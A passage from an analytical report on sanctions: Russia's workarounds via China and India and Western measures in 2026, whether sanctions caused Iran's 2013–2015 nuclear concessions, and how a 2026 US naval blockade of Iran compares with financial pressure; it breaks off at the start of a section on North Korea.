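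China was a much bigger substitute. American officials said in 2024 that China had supplied about 90 percent of Russia's imports of microelectronics in 2023 and about 70 percent of its imports of machine tools late that year. Some were Chinese products, and some were Western-designed goods that passed through Chinese dealers.

BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute, found that between 2021 and 2024 Chinese exporters raised their prices to Russia for goods under Western export controls by 87 percent on average, but by only 9 percent for other buyers. Relative to other buyers, prices to Russia rose by about 72 percent, so a fixed budget bought about 42 percent less. Part of the rise may reflect a switch to better models as Western suppliers left.

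The mark-up affects weapons less than its size suggests. A hypothetical missile that costs $1 million and contains $20,000 worth of foreign chips would cost only 1.4 percent more if the chips became 72 percent more expensive. A civilian factory that has to replace all its machine tools pays the full mark-up on them.

### What Europe and Britain added in autumn 2026

European governments kept adding restrictions through the autumn, while Washington both tightened and eased its sanctions. President Trump signed a law on September 18 that expanded the sanctions on Russia, and the Treasury acted against A7 on October 1. On October 9 it licensed trade in Russian diesel, including imports into the United States, until April 2027, as The Tribune's *US Treasury’s OFAC issues licence permitting Russian-origin diesel fuel imports* (2026) reported. On October 15 it let Lukoil's filling stations abroad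 stay open, also until April 2027.

In early October Britain sanctioned 38 more targets. They included two oil companies, 12 tankers, three crypto exchanges, two payment platforms and 17 firms or people that supplied goods to the arms industry, one of them a European tied to a foreign exporter of machine tools (FCDO's *New UK sanctions hit the money, oil and supply chains*). By November 12 Britain had sanctioned all ten of Russia's largest oil producers, which no other country had done, according to Kyiv Independent's *UK says it's 1st country to target all of Russia's top 10*.

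In mid-November the EU blacklisted 113 people and organisations, including nearly 50 banks and financial institutions. On November 23 the European Commission proposed the EU's 22nd sanctions package. It would ban transactions with about 60 more Russian banks and disconnect them from SWIFT, blacklist more than 70 additional ships and ban every tanker with Russian insurance. PortNews' *EU moves to ban all tankers insured in Russia under new sanctions* (2026) reports that all 27 member states must approve the package and that the Commission had not explained how it would enforce the insurance ban.

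The EU had still not used its strongest measure against Russian oil, a ban on all maritime services for it. In April 2026 it adopted the legal basis for the ban, which would reduce the volume Russia can ship, but the ban takes effect only if the G7 and its partners agree. They had little reason to agree while oil was above $100 a barrel.

### Who can close the ways round

Getting round the sanctions might cost Russia $39 billion a year, or about 1.5 percent of an economy worth roughly $2.5 trillion. This assumes that the discount on its oil costs $20 billion, that payment detours cost 2 percent of $700 billion in trade, or $14 billion, and that mark-ups on controlled goods cost $5 billion. The discount and the payment fees are guesses within the ranges above. The total leaves out markets that Russia has lost altogether, such as most of its gas sales to Europe, which is one reason it is so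 much smaller than Itskhoki and Mukhin's estimate of a 4 percent loss of income.

Much of the discount goes to the buyers. Between December 2022 and August 2026, China bought 50 percent of Russia's crude exports and India 37 percent. If India stopped buying, China could demand a lower price for the extra barrels. Russia exports 1.6 billion barrels a year, so a further $10 off each would cost it $16 billion a year, even if it still sold them all. Western sanctions gave China this bargaining power, which it can use for its own ends.

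India has been easier to influence than China. Its refiners cut their purchases sharply after the sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, when oil was plentiful and other sellers could replace Russia. They went back once the Gulf was in crisis and they had an American licence, and in October India bought a record €6.4 billion of Russian fossil fuels. China bought €10.7 billion that month. Stopping those purchases would mean threatening large Chinese banks and refiners, which could invite retaliation against the United States. The EU was Russia's third-largest customer, buying €2.2 billion.

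A financial leader's power over Russia therefore depends largely on what it can make China and India give up, which changes with the oil market. So far the two governments have mostly used their position to buy cheap oil rather than to press Russia to end the war.

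## Attributing a concession: Iran from 2012 to 2025

Russia has conceded nothing important under sanctions. The strongest claimed success for financial pressure is Iran, which accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in July 2015, three years after the United States and Europe cut it off from most of the world's banks. President Obama said that sanctions had been the only way to get Iran to negotiate.

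If sanctions caused the agreement, Iran would not have made it without them. Nobody can observe what Iran would have done without sanctions, but we can work out when it would have conceded, and on what terms, if something else had been the cause. The return of US sanctions in 2018 also helps, because several of the other conditions had changed by then.

### The measures of 2012

In December 2011 the United States passed a law penalizing foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. A bank was exempt if its home country significantly reduced its purchases of Iranian oil, which Washington would check every six months. In January 2012 the EU banned new contracts for Iranian oil, gave buyers until July 1 to end existing ones and froze the central bank's assets. SWIFT disconnected the sanctioned Iranian banks in March. The IMF's *Islamic Republic of Iran 2014 Article IV Consultation* (2014)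 lists these steps and the American rules that, from February 2013, kept Iran's oil earnings in the buyer's country, where Iran could spend them only on that country's goods.

Iran's crude exports fell from 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.1 million in the first nine months of 2013, according to *Iran’s oil exports not expected to increase significantly despite recent negotiations* (2013) by the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. Much of the initial drop came from an EU ban on insuring the cargoes, since European insurers covered about 95 percent of the world's tankers. Exports dropped below 1 million barrels a day in July 2012 but recovered somewhat within two months, after Japan, South Korea and India guaranteed the ships and China and India accepted an Iranian insurer.

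The annual figures come from the IMF (2014). Iran's fiscal year ends on March 20.

| | 2011/12 | 2012/13 | 2013/14 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas export income | $118.2 billion | $62.9 billion | $56.3 billion |
| Change in GDP | +3.0% | −5.8% | −1.7% |
| Average inflation | 21.5% | 30.5% | 35.2% |
| Official reserves | $92.2 billion | $104.4 billion | $107.7 billion |

The rial lost about 80 percent of its value on the parallel market. Reserves rose because Iran still exported more than it imported, but it could not bring much of the money home. Estimates at the time put the inaccessible part at $60 billion to $80 billion. The rise in total reserves was therefore a misleading sign of Iran's financial security.

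Sanctions caused only part of the damage. In December 2010 the government cut its subsidies on energy and food, and by the end of 2011 inflation had already risen from about 13 to 22 percent. The IMF also blames loose monetary policy. The output figures imply that oil and gas directly accounted for about half of the fall in GDP in 2012/13, and sanctions clearly caused most of that half. The other half is harder to divide between sanctions and domestic policy.

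In *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage*, Laudati and Pesaran (2021) estimate the longer-term effect of sanctions by relating an index of their intensity, built from coverage in six leading newspapers, to Iran's exchange rate, inflation and output from 1989 to 2020. They find that the economy might have grown by 4 to 5 percent a year without sanctions, instead of 3. Even one percentage point of lost growth a year, compounded over three decades, would leave Iran about a quarter poorer than it could have been. They urge caution because they cannot separate the effect of sanctions from that of the corruption and mismanagement that sanctions encouraged. They also cite a study that puts the loss from the 2011–14 sanctions at up to 17 percent of GDP, but that study attributes Iran's entire shortfall against a group of comparison countries to sanctions,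 including whatever the subsidy cuts caused.

### What Iran gave up

Iran reached an interim deal on November 24, 2013, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent, the level used in power plants, and got limited relief in return, including access to $4.2 billion of its trapped money. The sanctions on its oil sales stayed in place.

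The final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 14, 2015, capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent and its stockpile of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms, about 96 percent less than the more than 8,000 kilograms it held in early 2013. Iran also had to reduce its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from more than 12,000 installed to about 6,000 working ones of the oldest type. The University of Notre Dame notes that the sanctions were lifted only after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, had certified these steps and the removal of fuel from a reactor that could have produced plutonium.

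Since 2006 the UN Security Council had demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, but the agreement let it continue enriching. Both sides had made concessions, and the dispute is mainly about why they did.

### Four explanations

| Possible main cause | When Iran should have moved | What the terms should have looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Economic pain | As losses mounted after mid-2012, whoever was president | Closer to a full stop as the pain continued |
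| The 2013 election | After the new president took office in August 2013 | What the new president's team had favoured in the past |
| The American concession on enrichment | Soon after Washington made the offer | Limited enrichment under inspection |
| The threat of attack | When an attack seemed closest | Limits on the work most likely to provoke one |

In The National Interest's *5 Lessons from Getting Iran to the Table*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, argues against economic pain as the explanation for Iran's concessions. Iran agreed to resume talks in January 2012, nearly two weeks before the EU adopted its embargo and after Washington and the EU had stopped insisting that it suspend enrichment first. The two sides met five times over the following year with no sign of substantially narrowing their differences, although the sanctions were hurting Iran by late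 2012. Jenkins also says Iran had offered broadly the same concessions in 2005, when it faced no nuclear sanctions.

The January 2012 date is weaker evidence than it looks, because the American law targeting the Iranian central bank's partners had already passed, and Iran may have been reacting to that law or to the embargo it expected. The 2005 offer is stronger evidence, but Iran then had little enrichment capacity to dismantle. By 2013 it had a large enrichment industry, and agreeing to shrink it was a bigger concession than agreeing not to build it.

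The economy had also improved by the time Iran signed the final deal. The IMF (2015) reports growth of 3 percent in 2014/15 and inflation of around 10 percent in late 2015. But Iran first made concessions in the interim deal, when inflation was only a few months past its peak of 45 percent, so the later recovery does not count heavily against the pain explanation. By 2015 Iran could lose the limited sanctions relief it already had or gain much more, and companies were delaying investment until the sanctions ended.

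The election could explain how quickly the talks moved, but direct talks began before it. Hassan Rouhani, a former nuclear negotiator, won the presidency in June 2013 and had an interim deal less than four months after taking office. According to an Associated Press account in MPR News' *How the Iran deal happened* (2013), American and Iranian officials had met secretly at least five times since March, and the last four meetings, all under Rouhani, produced much of the agreement. Ali Akbar Salehi, the foreign minister under the previous president, told an Iranian newspaper that Rouhani had not known about the secret channel until after his election and "was in disbelief" (Al-Monitor, 2015). Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, who had the final say on nuclear policy, had therefore allowed direct talks before Rouhani's election. In a March 2013 speech, he said that he was not optimistic about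 them but "not opposed either", according to *Khamenei on U.S.-Iran Talks*, a timeline from the United States Institute of Peace.

Sanctions could also have worked partly through the election. Rouhani campaigned on improving living standards by reaching a nuclear deal that would lift sanctions. If economic pain won him votes, sanctions deserve some of the credit for the deal, but not all of it, because inflation also had domestic causes and conservative politicians had been fighting among themselves since the disputed election of 2009. LSE's *The Iran nuclear deal* (2015) stresses these divisions and Khamenei's domestic reasons for supporting the agreement.

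The main source for the American concession is Robert Einhorn, a former US negotiator. He told Al-Monitor (2014) that the secret channel got under way after Obama let Iran know he could accept a limited enrichment programme. William Burns, who led the American side in those talks, wrote that the United States could not "wish or bomb away" Iran's knowledge of how to enrich uranium (Burns, 2015). The National Iranian American Council (NIAC), an advocacy group that supported the deal, says that by January 2013 Iran could have made enough material for a bomb in 8 to 12 weeks. According to NIAC, Obama had meant to save the concession for the end of the negotiations but offered it early because he feared Iran would reach that point before the sanctions forced it to yield.

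Iran also feared an attack. In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly drew a red line at the amount of 20 percent enriched uranium needed for one bomb, and Iran kept its stock below that amount by converting some of the material into another form. This looks like a response to a threat, but it was much narrower than the 2015 limits. The prospect of war also pushed Washington towards compromise. According to a book extract in ThePrint, Obama, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service and others believed a strike would only embolden Iran and give it a justification for building a weapon.

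The timing doesn't show what led Iran to concede, because the secret talks, the offer on enrichment, the peak of inflation and the change of president all came within a few months of each other. The terms are more informative. Iran kept enrichment, which it would probably have lost if economic pain alone had decided the matter, but it gave up most of the uranium it had accumulated, which is hard to explain by an American concession alone. Khamenei's account of the first offer includes both a concession and sanctions relief, which would have been worth something to Iran only if the sanctions hurt. According to posts collected by USIP, he said in 2015 that an intermediary had told Iran, under the previous government, that Washington would recognise it as a nuclear power and gradually lift the sanctions within six months.

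Sanctions were therefore probably a necessary part of the bargain, but very unlikely to have been enough without the American concession on enrichment. On Hufbauer and colleagues' scale, scores of 3 for the outcome and 3 for the contribution of sanctions would make the case only just a success. Pape would probably not count it as a success, since the American concession is at least as credible an explanation as the sanctions.

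### The return of sanctions in 2018

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. American sanctions returned in two stages, in August and November. Buyers left before the oil sanctions took effect, and Iran's exports of crude and condensate, a light oil, fell from 2.7 million barrels a day in June to 1.9 million in September, according to the EIA. In 2020 Iran produced less than 2 million barrels of crude a day, the lowest in almost forty years (EIA, *Iran’s crude oil production fell to an almost 40-year low in 2020*, 2021), compared with 2.8 million in November 2013. The pandemic explains part of that fall.

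The newspaper index supports the same conclusion. It runs from 0 to 1, and Laudati and Pesaran find a median of 0.63 from mid-2018 to late 2020, compared with 0.45 from 2012 to 2014. The index peaked higher in the earlier campaign, at 1.0 against 0.82, but stayed high for longer in the later one. It may partly reflect how much journalists wrote about Trump, so it is better evidence that the later pressure was comparable to the earlier pressure than that it was worse.

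Iran waited about a year and then began to break the limits. In April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 percent, which is technically close to the 90 percent used in weapons. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of this material and had signed no new agreement.

| | 2012–15 | 2018–20 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's president | Ahmadinejad, then Rouhani | Rouhani | Masoud Pezeshkian, a reformist |
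| American terms on enrichment | Limited enrichment, after 2013 | None | None |
| Europe's position | Joined the sanctions | Opposed them | Restored UN sanctions in September |
| Threat of attack | Israeli threats | American killing of a senior general in 2020 | Carried out in June |
| Result | Agreement | Iran exceeded the limits | No agreement |

Rouhani, who had accepted the 2015 agreement, remained president until August 2021. He faced similar economic pain but refused to accept another agreement, so the combination of economic pain and a pragmatic president was not sufficient to produce a concession. The remaining explanations for the different outcomes are the role of US allies, the size of the demand and the credibility of sanctions relief.

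### Allies, and the failure of INSTEX

European governments wanted to preserve the agreement, and the EU revived a law that forbade European firms to obey the American sanctions. Firms with business in the United States mostly left Iran anyway, because they had more to lose in the American market.

In January 2019 France, Germany and Britain created a company called INSTEX (the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges) to handle trade with Iran without dollars or SWIFT. It relied on netting, the method that Russian and Chinese traders have used since 2022. European buyers of Iranian goods would pay European exporters, and Iranian importers would pay Iranian exporters.

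INSTEX could clear little trade because Europe had stopped buying Iranian oil and bought little else from Iran. If European firms sold Iran €100 million of goods and bought only €10 million, INSTEX could clear only €10 million each way. Firms also feared that using it would attract American penalties. INSTEX completed only one transaction, for a shipment of medical goods in March 2020, and its owners liquidated it in March 2023.

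The 2018 campaign did enormous damage to Iran without allied support, which weakens the common view that it failed to hurt Iran because Washington acted alone. The allies mattered in the bargaining. In 2013 Iran could deal with six powers that all accepted some enrichment and were ready to lift sanctions together. In 2018 the Europeans offered relief they couldn't deliver, and the Americans, who could deliver it, asked far more of Iran. China later became the main buyer of Iran's oil, which gave Iran an income without a deal.

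### The size of the demand and the credibility of relief

Two weeks after the United States left the agreement, its secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, set out twelve demands. They included a permanent end to enrichment, an end to support for armed groups such as Hezbollah, and withdrawal from Syria. In 2013 Washington had wanted limits on Iran's nuclear programme, but now it wanted Iran to give up that programme and most of its regional policy, which the Iranian government saw as essential to its security. More economic pain could not win these concessions unless it threatened the government more than conceding would.

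The government also has to believe that relief will arrive and last. Suppose sanctions cost it $50 billion a year and the disputed programme is worth $30 billion a year to it. If relief is certain, giving up the programme leaves the government $20 billion a year better off. If it sees only a 40 percent chance of lasting relief, the expected relief is worth $20 billion a year, so it keeps the programme. Sanctions would then have to cost more than $75 billion a year to win the concession, compared with $30 billion if relief were certain. If the chance were near zero, no realistic level of sanctions would be enough.

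Iran had two reasons to think the chance was low. The first came before Trump took office. In June 2016, five months after the nuclear sanctions formally ended, Khamenei complained that the banking problem was unsolved, that insurance for Iran's tankers was still limited and that its oil money had not arrived, according to USIP. He had an interest in blaming the Americans, but Laudati and Pesaran also say that many banks and companies outside the United States stayed away because they feared the remaining American sanctions, money laundering and the weakness of Iran's own banks. A government can order banks to leave a country more easily than it can order them to return, so an offer to lift financial sanctions is weak in a negotiation.

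The second reason was the American withdrawal. In talks on reviving the agreement in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and President Biden could not give one. Iran's only remedy for a breach by another party was to stop observing the limits on its nuclear programme, whereas any other participating government could bring back the UN sanctions by complaining that Iran was violating the agreement. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto this procedure, known as snapback.

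### From maximum pressure to snapback in 2025

After returning to office in January 2025, Trump revived his maximum pressure campaign and threatened to bomb Iran if it refused a deal. Iran International reported that after five rounds of talks, Iran still insisted on enriching uranium at home and refused to send its whole stock of highly enriched uranium abroad. On June 4 Khamenei rejected the latest American proposal and said Washington wanted to dismantle Iran's entire nuclear industry (Euronews, 2025). Nine days later Israel attacked Iran, beginning a twelve-day war in which American aircraft bombed the main enrichment sites.

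Bombing did not produce an agreement either. Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure in late August and offered to delay it by up to six months if Iran let inspectors return fully, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran reached a partial understanding with the IAEA, but the Europeans thought it insufficient. On September 23 Khamenei ruled out talks with the United States because it had "already predetermined the outcome", namely an end to enrichment (Iran International). The UN sanctions returned a few days later, though Russia and China refused to recognise them.

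The economy deteriorated quickly. On December 28 the rial hit a record low of nearly 1.5 million to the dollar, having lost about 40 percent of its value since the June war, and food prices were 72 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Lister of CNN. He gives December inflation as 42.2 percent, while The National (2026) gives 52.6 percent. The lower figure is probably a twelve-month average and the higher one a comparison with the previous December. The World Bank expected GDP to shrink by 1.7 percent in 2025. The IMF estimated growth of 0.6 percent, according to an earlier article in The National (2026).

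Merchants in Tehran's bazaar went on strike at the end of December, and protests spread across the country. Sanctions were again only part of the cause. Oil fell by 18 percent in 2025 to about $60 a barrel, far below the $165 Iran needed to balance its budget, and the government had just raised fuel prices, according to ThePrint. Dawn's *Iran’s economy faces rocky road amid rising prices, falling currency* adds that the budget assumed oil exports of 1.85 million barrels a day, while the IMF projected 1.1 million. MERIP's *Governing Crisis* (2026) also blames the government's reliance on austerity and repression.

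At the end of 2025 Iran had still not agreed to stop enriching uranium. In the earlier campaign, sixteen months passed between the start of the EU embargo and the interim deal. Iran had been under the restored UN sanctions for only about five months when war broke out again in early 2026, so nobody can know whether the sanctions alone would have led it to concede.

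## Separating finance from force: Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel began a war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and from April American warships kept ships from reaching or leaving Iran's ports. Iran has therefore faced financial pressure alone and, a few years later, financial pressure backed by a naval blockade. Comparing the results gives a rough measure of what force adds.

### The order of events

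The opening air strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. About a quarter of the world's seaborne oil passed through the strait before the war. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on April 8, but direct talks in Islamabad failed a few days later. On April 13, US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, began blocking all traffic to and from Iranian ports, according to its *U.S. to Blockade Ships Entering or Exiting Iranian Ports* (2026).

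The blockade ended on June 18, one day after Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war and reopen the strait (Shafaq News' *US lifts naval blockade on Iranian ports* (2026)). Fighting resumed on July 8. Accounts differ by a day on when the blockade returned. Trump announced its return on July 13, but it took effect at 4 p.m. Washington time on July 14, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces to Resume Naval Blockade Against Iran* (2026). On August 24 the US Treasury added a campaign of financial sanctions called Operation Economic Outcast.

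| Period in 2026 | Days | Blockade | August sanctions | Fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 28 to April 13 | 44 | No | No | Heavy until the ceasefire of April 8 |
| April 13 to June 18 | 66 | Yes | No | Ceasefire |
| June 18 to July 14 | 26 | No | No | Resumed on July 8 |
| July 14 to August 24 | 41 | Yes | No | American strikes, then a pause |
| August 24 to December 2 | 100 | Yes | Yes | Limited strikes |

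The August sanctions were never in effect without the blockade, so evidence from 2026 can show what a blockade added to older sanctions, but not what the new sanctions would have done alone.

### The oil that sanctions missed

A small Chinese refiner with no dollar business has little to fear from sanctions. Even in 2020, at the height of Trump's first maximum pressure campaign, Iran sold more than 440,000 barrels of oil a day, according to an Economist article that Infobae republished in Spanish. The pandemic reduced world demand for oil that year, so Iran would probably have sold more under the same sanctions in a normal year.

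A warship can stop a cargo whether or not the refiner buying it needs dollars. During the first blockade, American forces turned back more than 140 ships, disabled nine that refused to obey and let through more than 50 carrying humanitarian goods. Some ships got past in the first week. The second blockade was harsher. In September alone, American forces disabled or sank at least eight Iranian tankers, according to The Economist. Iran loaded no crude at its export terminals that month, which the cargo-tracking firm Kpler says had not happened since the 1979 revolution (Ma, *Iran's currency is getting obliterated*, 2026).

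The blockade also cut trade that sanctions had only reduced. China usually buys more than $4 billion of Iranian goods other than oil each year, but it bought only $746 million in the first eight months of 2026, 67 percent less than in the same period of 2025. Almost all of that fall came before the August sanctions. Iran has tried to send goods by truck, by rail and across the Caspian Sea, but The Economist calculates that it would take 2,800 tank wagons to replace one large tanker.

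CENTCOM estimated in early November that the blockade had kept Iran from exporting more than $25 billion of crude (Ben Ari 2026, *Breakthrough ahead?*). At $90 a barrel, that is about 1.5 million barrels a day over the blockade. This is plausible because it falls between the IMF's pre-war projection of 1.1 million and the higher figure in Iran's budget. But the $25 billion overstates Iran's loss, because Iran can sell the oil later and sanctions would have kept it from spending some of the money.

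### Stored oil and trapped money

Iran kept selling oil for months after the blockade returned. Kpler estimated that 90 million barrels of its oil were already in tankers at sea in mid-July and would run out by mid-October. That works out to about a million barrels a day, more than twice what Iran sold in 2020 and close to what the IMF had expected before the war. The blockade would therefore have had little effect on Chinese buyers until the autumn.

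By early October only about 10 million barrels remained outside the blockade line, down from more than 120 million before the war. Payments for the last deliveries could continue until December. The blockade therefore needed about three months to stop Iran's deliveries and up to two more to stop its income.

Financial sanctions kept Iran from freely using the money even from oil it delivered. In late September Pezeshkian complained on Fox News that Iran could not get its money out of a country it had supplied, which Ma identifies as China. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Iran could spend only $40 of every $100 its customers owed. Sanctions would then have taken $60 of every $100 in completed sales, and the blockade would have cost Iran only $40 of every $100 in sales it prevented. By November, the blockade would have cost Iran $10 billion in usable money, not $25 billion.

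### What the August sanctions added

According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*, the August campaign made anyone working in five more Iranian sectors (digital assets, technology, gold, aviation and shipping) liable to sanctions and named nearly 60 new targets on the first day. The Treasury also said it would give every country a deadline for shutting down the Iranian business that American officials had identified.

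The Treasury's first move against a bank was cautious. On August 28 it proposed to cut off the correspondent accounts of five United Arab Emirates branches of Banque Misr, an Egyptian bank (Debevoise's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026)). Other governments then acted against Iranian banks. Turkey revoked the licence of Bank Mellat in September, Lebanon revoked Bank Saderat's in October, and the Emirates restricted the branches of Bank Melli, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Marks 100 Days of 'Operation Economic Outcast'* (2026).

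American pressure probably explains much of this, but not all. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours sanctions, notes that the Emirates moved to cut direct trade and financial ties with Iran days before the campaign began. Iran had been attacking countries in the region that host American bases, which gave Gulf governments their own reasons to cut ties.

Aviation shows more clearly what sanctions could do without ships. The Treasury threatened foreign companies that refuelled or serviced Iranian aircraft, and the measure took effect on September 23. Over the next two weeks Tehran's international airport recorded 153 arrivals and departures, compared with 989 a year earlier. The war must already have removed some flights, so sanctions do not account for the whole 85 percent fall.

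On December 2 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the campaign had halted Iran's oil trade. Judging by the timing, most of the credit belongs to the navy. On the day the campaign began, William Jackson of the consultancy Capital Economics wrote that the blockade had cut Iran's financial lifeline (quoted in Scribner 2026, *5 ways Iran's economy is wilting under Trump's pressure*). Iran's central bank governor had already said that oil exports were at zero.

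The rial's fall is harder to interpret. A dollar cost 1.65 million rials just before the war, 2.02 million on August 24 and about 3 million in late November. Its price rose by about 3 percent a month before the new sanctions and about 13 percent a month after them. The sanctions may not explain all of this acceleration, because the stored oil was running out over the same months, and anyone who expected Iran to run short of dollars had a reason to buy them early. The central bank sold $2 billion of foreign currency in September, which only slowed the rial's fall.

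Consumer prices in the month to November 21 were 85.8 percent higher than a year earlier, according to *'Break the blockade'*, an AFP report in The Times of Israel. The rate was 87.9 percent in July, so it barely changed while the rial lost a third of its value. Prices rose about as fast as in the same months of 2025, when the rial was also falling. Ma reports a forecast that GDP will shrink by 5.4 percent in 2026, slightly less than the 5.8 percent drop of 2012/13, when Iran faced sanctions without a war. Because the forecast was made in wartime, it may well be too optimistic.

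### Counter-pressure through the Strait of Hormuz

Iran can disrupt the strait by making shipowners and insurers fear mines and missiles, without defeating the US Navy. Iranian forces attacked at least ten merchant ships there in the two weeks before The Economist's article in early October. On December 1 alone, the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, said five tankers had struck sea mines, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January*. Iran may have described some of these incidents inaccurately. Ben Ari cites a Reuters report that, in at least one case, a small boat had attached mines to a tanker.

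The closure raised oil prices around the world, which made fuel more expensive for American motorists and, as a side effect, enriched Russia. It also made the war less popular in the United States, which AFP cites as part of the reason Trump's Republicans lost both houses of Congress in November. Although Iran could not lift the blockade, it could increase the economic and political damage to the United States while the blockade lasted.

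Iran's hold on the strait has weakened. According to IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*, Gulf producers exported about 13 million barrels a day in November, roughly 80 percent of the pre-war level, and about two thirds of that went through the strait in convoys guarded by American forces. Iran was therefore keeping only about 3 million barrels a day off the market, while the blockade had stopped nearly all of its own exports.

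The speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, responded on December 1 by threatening oil on ships and also at docks and in pipelines, where convoys would not protect it. A day later the chief of staff of the armed forces, Ali Abdollahi, threatened the region's oil terminals if anyone attacked Iran's own energy plants. The Revolutionary Guards' navy also said it would soon act against the blockade and might target American military and civilian interests across the region, according to The Straits Times' *Iran will soon carry out plans to counter US blockade*.

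Each side's pressure made it harder for the other to stop. Reuters' sources described September negotiations in which Washington wanted concessions before easing the blockade and Tehran wanted the blockade eased first (The Straits Times, *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz*, 2026).

### What Iran has offered

The June memorandum is the closest thing to a concession under the blockade. After 66 days, Iran agreed to reopen the strait within 30 days, and the United States lifted the blockade. But Iran had closed the strait only because of the war, so reopening it would have reversed a step Iran had taken since February. The deal also broke down within about three weeks.

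In its later offers, Iran proposed to reopen the strait faster. In September its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, proposed to reopen it within a week if the United States met certain conditions, and Trump refused. By late November Iran was offering to do it in two days. Regional sources told Reuters in September that Iran would also move its demand for transit fees out of the main agreement and into a side document. These changes are evidence that the blockade hurt Iran, though diplomats disagreed about the September offer. Some saw it as a sign of distress, while others thought Iran knew Trump would reject it and wanted to be able to blame him if the fighting resumed.

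Iran made no concessions on its nuclear programme. It demanded an end to the blockade, the oil sanctions and the war on all fronts, and the release of its frozen assets, as conditions for nuclear talks. It refused to let UN inspectors visit the damaged sites while the war lasted, and it would not discuss sending its highly enriched uranium abroad.

On December 1 Trump told reporters, "We're not looking for an agreement in any way, shape or form." JNS's *Secretary Bessent* reports that he said the blockade would last as long as the United States needed it. In August the Treasury had offered Iran a choice between isolation and a path back into the world economy. If Trump meant what he said, Iran no longer had that choice and could not win relief by making concessions. The blockade would then have become a way of weakening Iran, or of waiting for its government to fall, rather than a way of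 coercing it.

He may not have meant his refusal to negotiate, since refusing can be a way of asking for better terms. Qatar, one of the mediators, said on the same day that contacts between all the parties were continuing, and Trump had already said he would wait until the new year to decide what to do.

### Whether the pressure needs more time

By early December 2026 there was no settlement, and people who had followed the same events drew opposite conclusions from them.

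Supporters of the blockade can argue that it had hardly started to work. Iran was still due to receive its last oil payments in December, so its government had not yet spent a month without oil income, which normally supplies about a third of the state budget. Iran also held out far longer in the earlier campaign before it made the interim deal of 2013. Dennis Ross, a former American negotiator, said in September that the blockade was strangling Iran. Ahmad Zeidabadi, an Iranian analyst, reads the threats to break the blockade as a sign that the pressure was starting to work. In November Pezeshkian admitted on state television that Iran had no money, according to the Russian weekly Expert.

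The sceptics can point out that Iran had lost its leader, much of its trade and half its currency's value without changing its position on the issue Washington cared about most. Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that opposes military intervention, told AFP that some Iranian officials do not believe the country is close to collapse. In Expert, the Russian scholar Grigory Lukyanov says the leadership is more united than ever and the Revolutionary Guards have gained influence. Protests over prices and unpaid wages spread in the autumn, but security forces contained them.

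The sceptical view better fits the facts up to early December, since Iran's only real change of position was over the strait. A few months without oil income could still shift it on other issues. An Iranian offer on uranium or inspections while the blockade continues would be a sign of this, but another promise to reopen the strait quickly would show little.

American politics may end the test before it produces a result. Democrats take control of Congress on January 3, and several senators were already trying to bar funding for the war. Parsi expects Iran to wait and see whether they succeed before it tries to break the blockade. Financial sanctions do not have this weakness, because the Treasury can keep a bank off the dollar network for decades at little cost, while the blockade was occupying 20 American warships on December 1, including two aircraft carriers.

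### What spoils the comparison

The bombing makes it hard to tell how much of the damage, and of the response to it, was due to financial sanctions. American forces struck dozens of military targets near the strait for seven hours on July 14, the day the blockade returned, according to CENTCOM (2026), and the two sides exchanged limited strikes in October and November. Some of the lost output and the flight from the rial must be due to the war. The White House did not treat finance as a separate instrument either. Its *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) presents the financial campaign as the endgame that follows the military one.

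Iran's leadership has also changed. Ali Khamenei, who had allowed the secret talks of 2013, died in an enemy attack, and his son Mojtaba replaced him in March. Nobody can tell whether the elder Khamenei would have bargained under the same pressure in 2026, so a change in Iran's behaviour since 2013 or 2020 may be unrelated to the kind of pressure it faced.

While combining a blockade with sanctions, the United States did not use its strongest financial measure, penalties on the large Chinese banks that had helped to fund Iran. Critics faulted Treasury officials for sparing the banks. One official replied that there was no need to go after China once Iran had no oil left to sell it, according to Arab News' *US Treasury says moves to isolate Iran's economy are working*. The blockade therefore left untested whether penalties on the banks could have stopped the last sales.

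Even if finance and force together did not make Iran yield, finance alone would not necessarily have done worse, because force may have added to the pressure while also making Iran less willing to give way. Iran made its 2013 concessions when nobody was bombing it and relief was on offer. A government has much less to gain from signing an agreement if it expects to be attacked anyway.

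## Testing the extreme case: North Korea

Nobody has bombed North Korea since the Korean War ended in 1953, although President Trump threatened to in 2017. For most of the past decade, it has had less access to foreign banks than almost any other state. Iran faced financial sanctions and military force together in 2026, so North Korea is a better guide to what financial isolation can do without an attack.

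### A small bank in Macau

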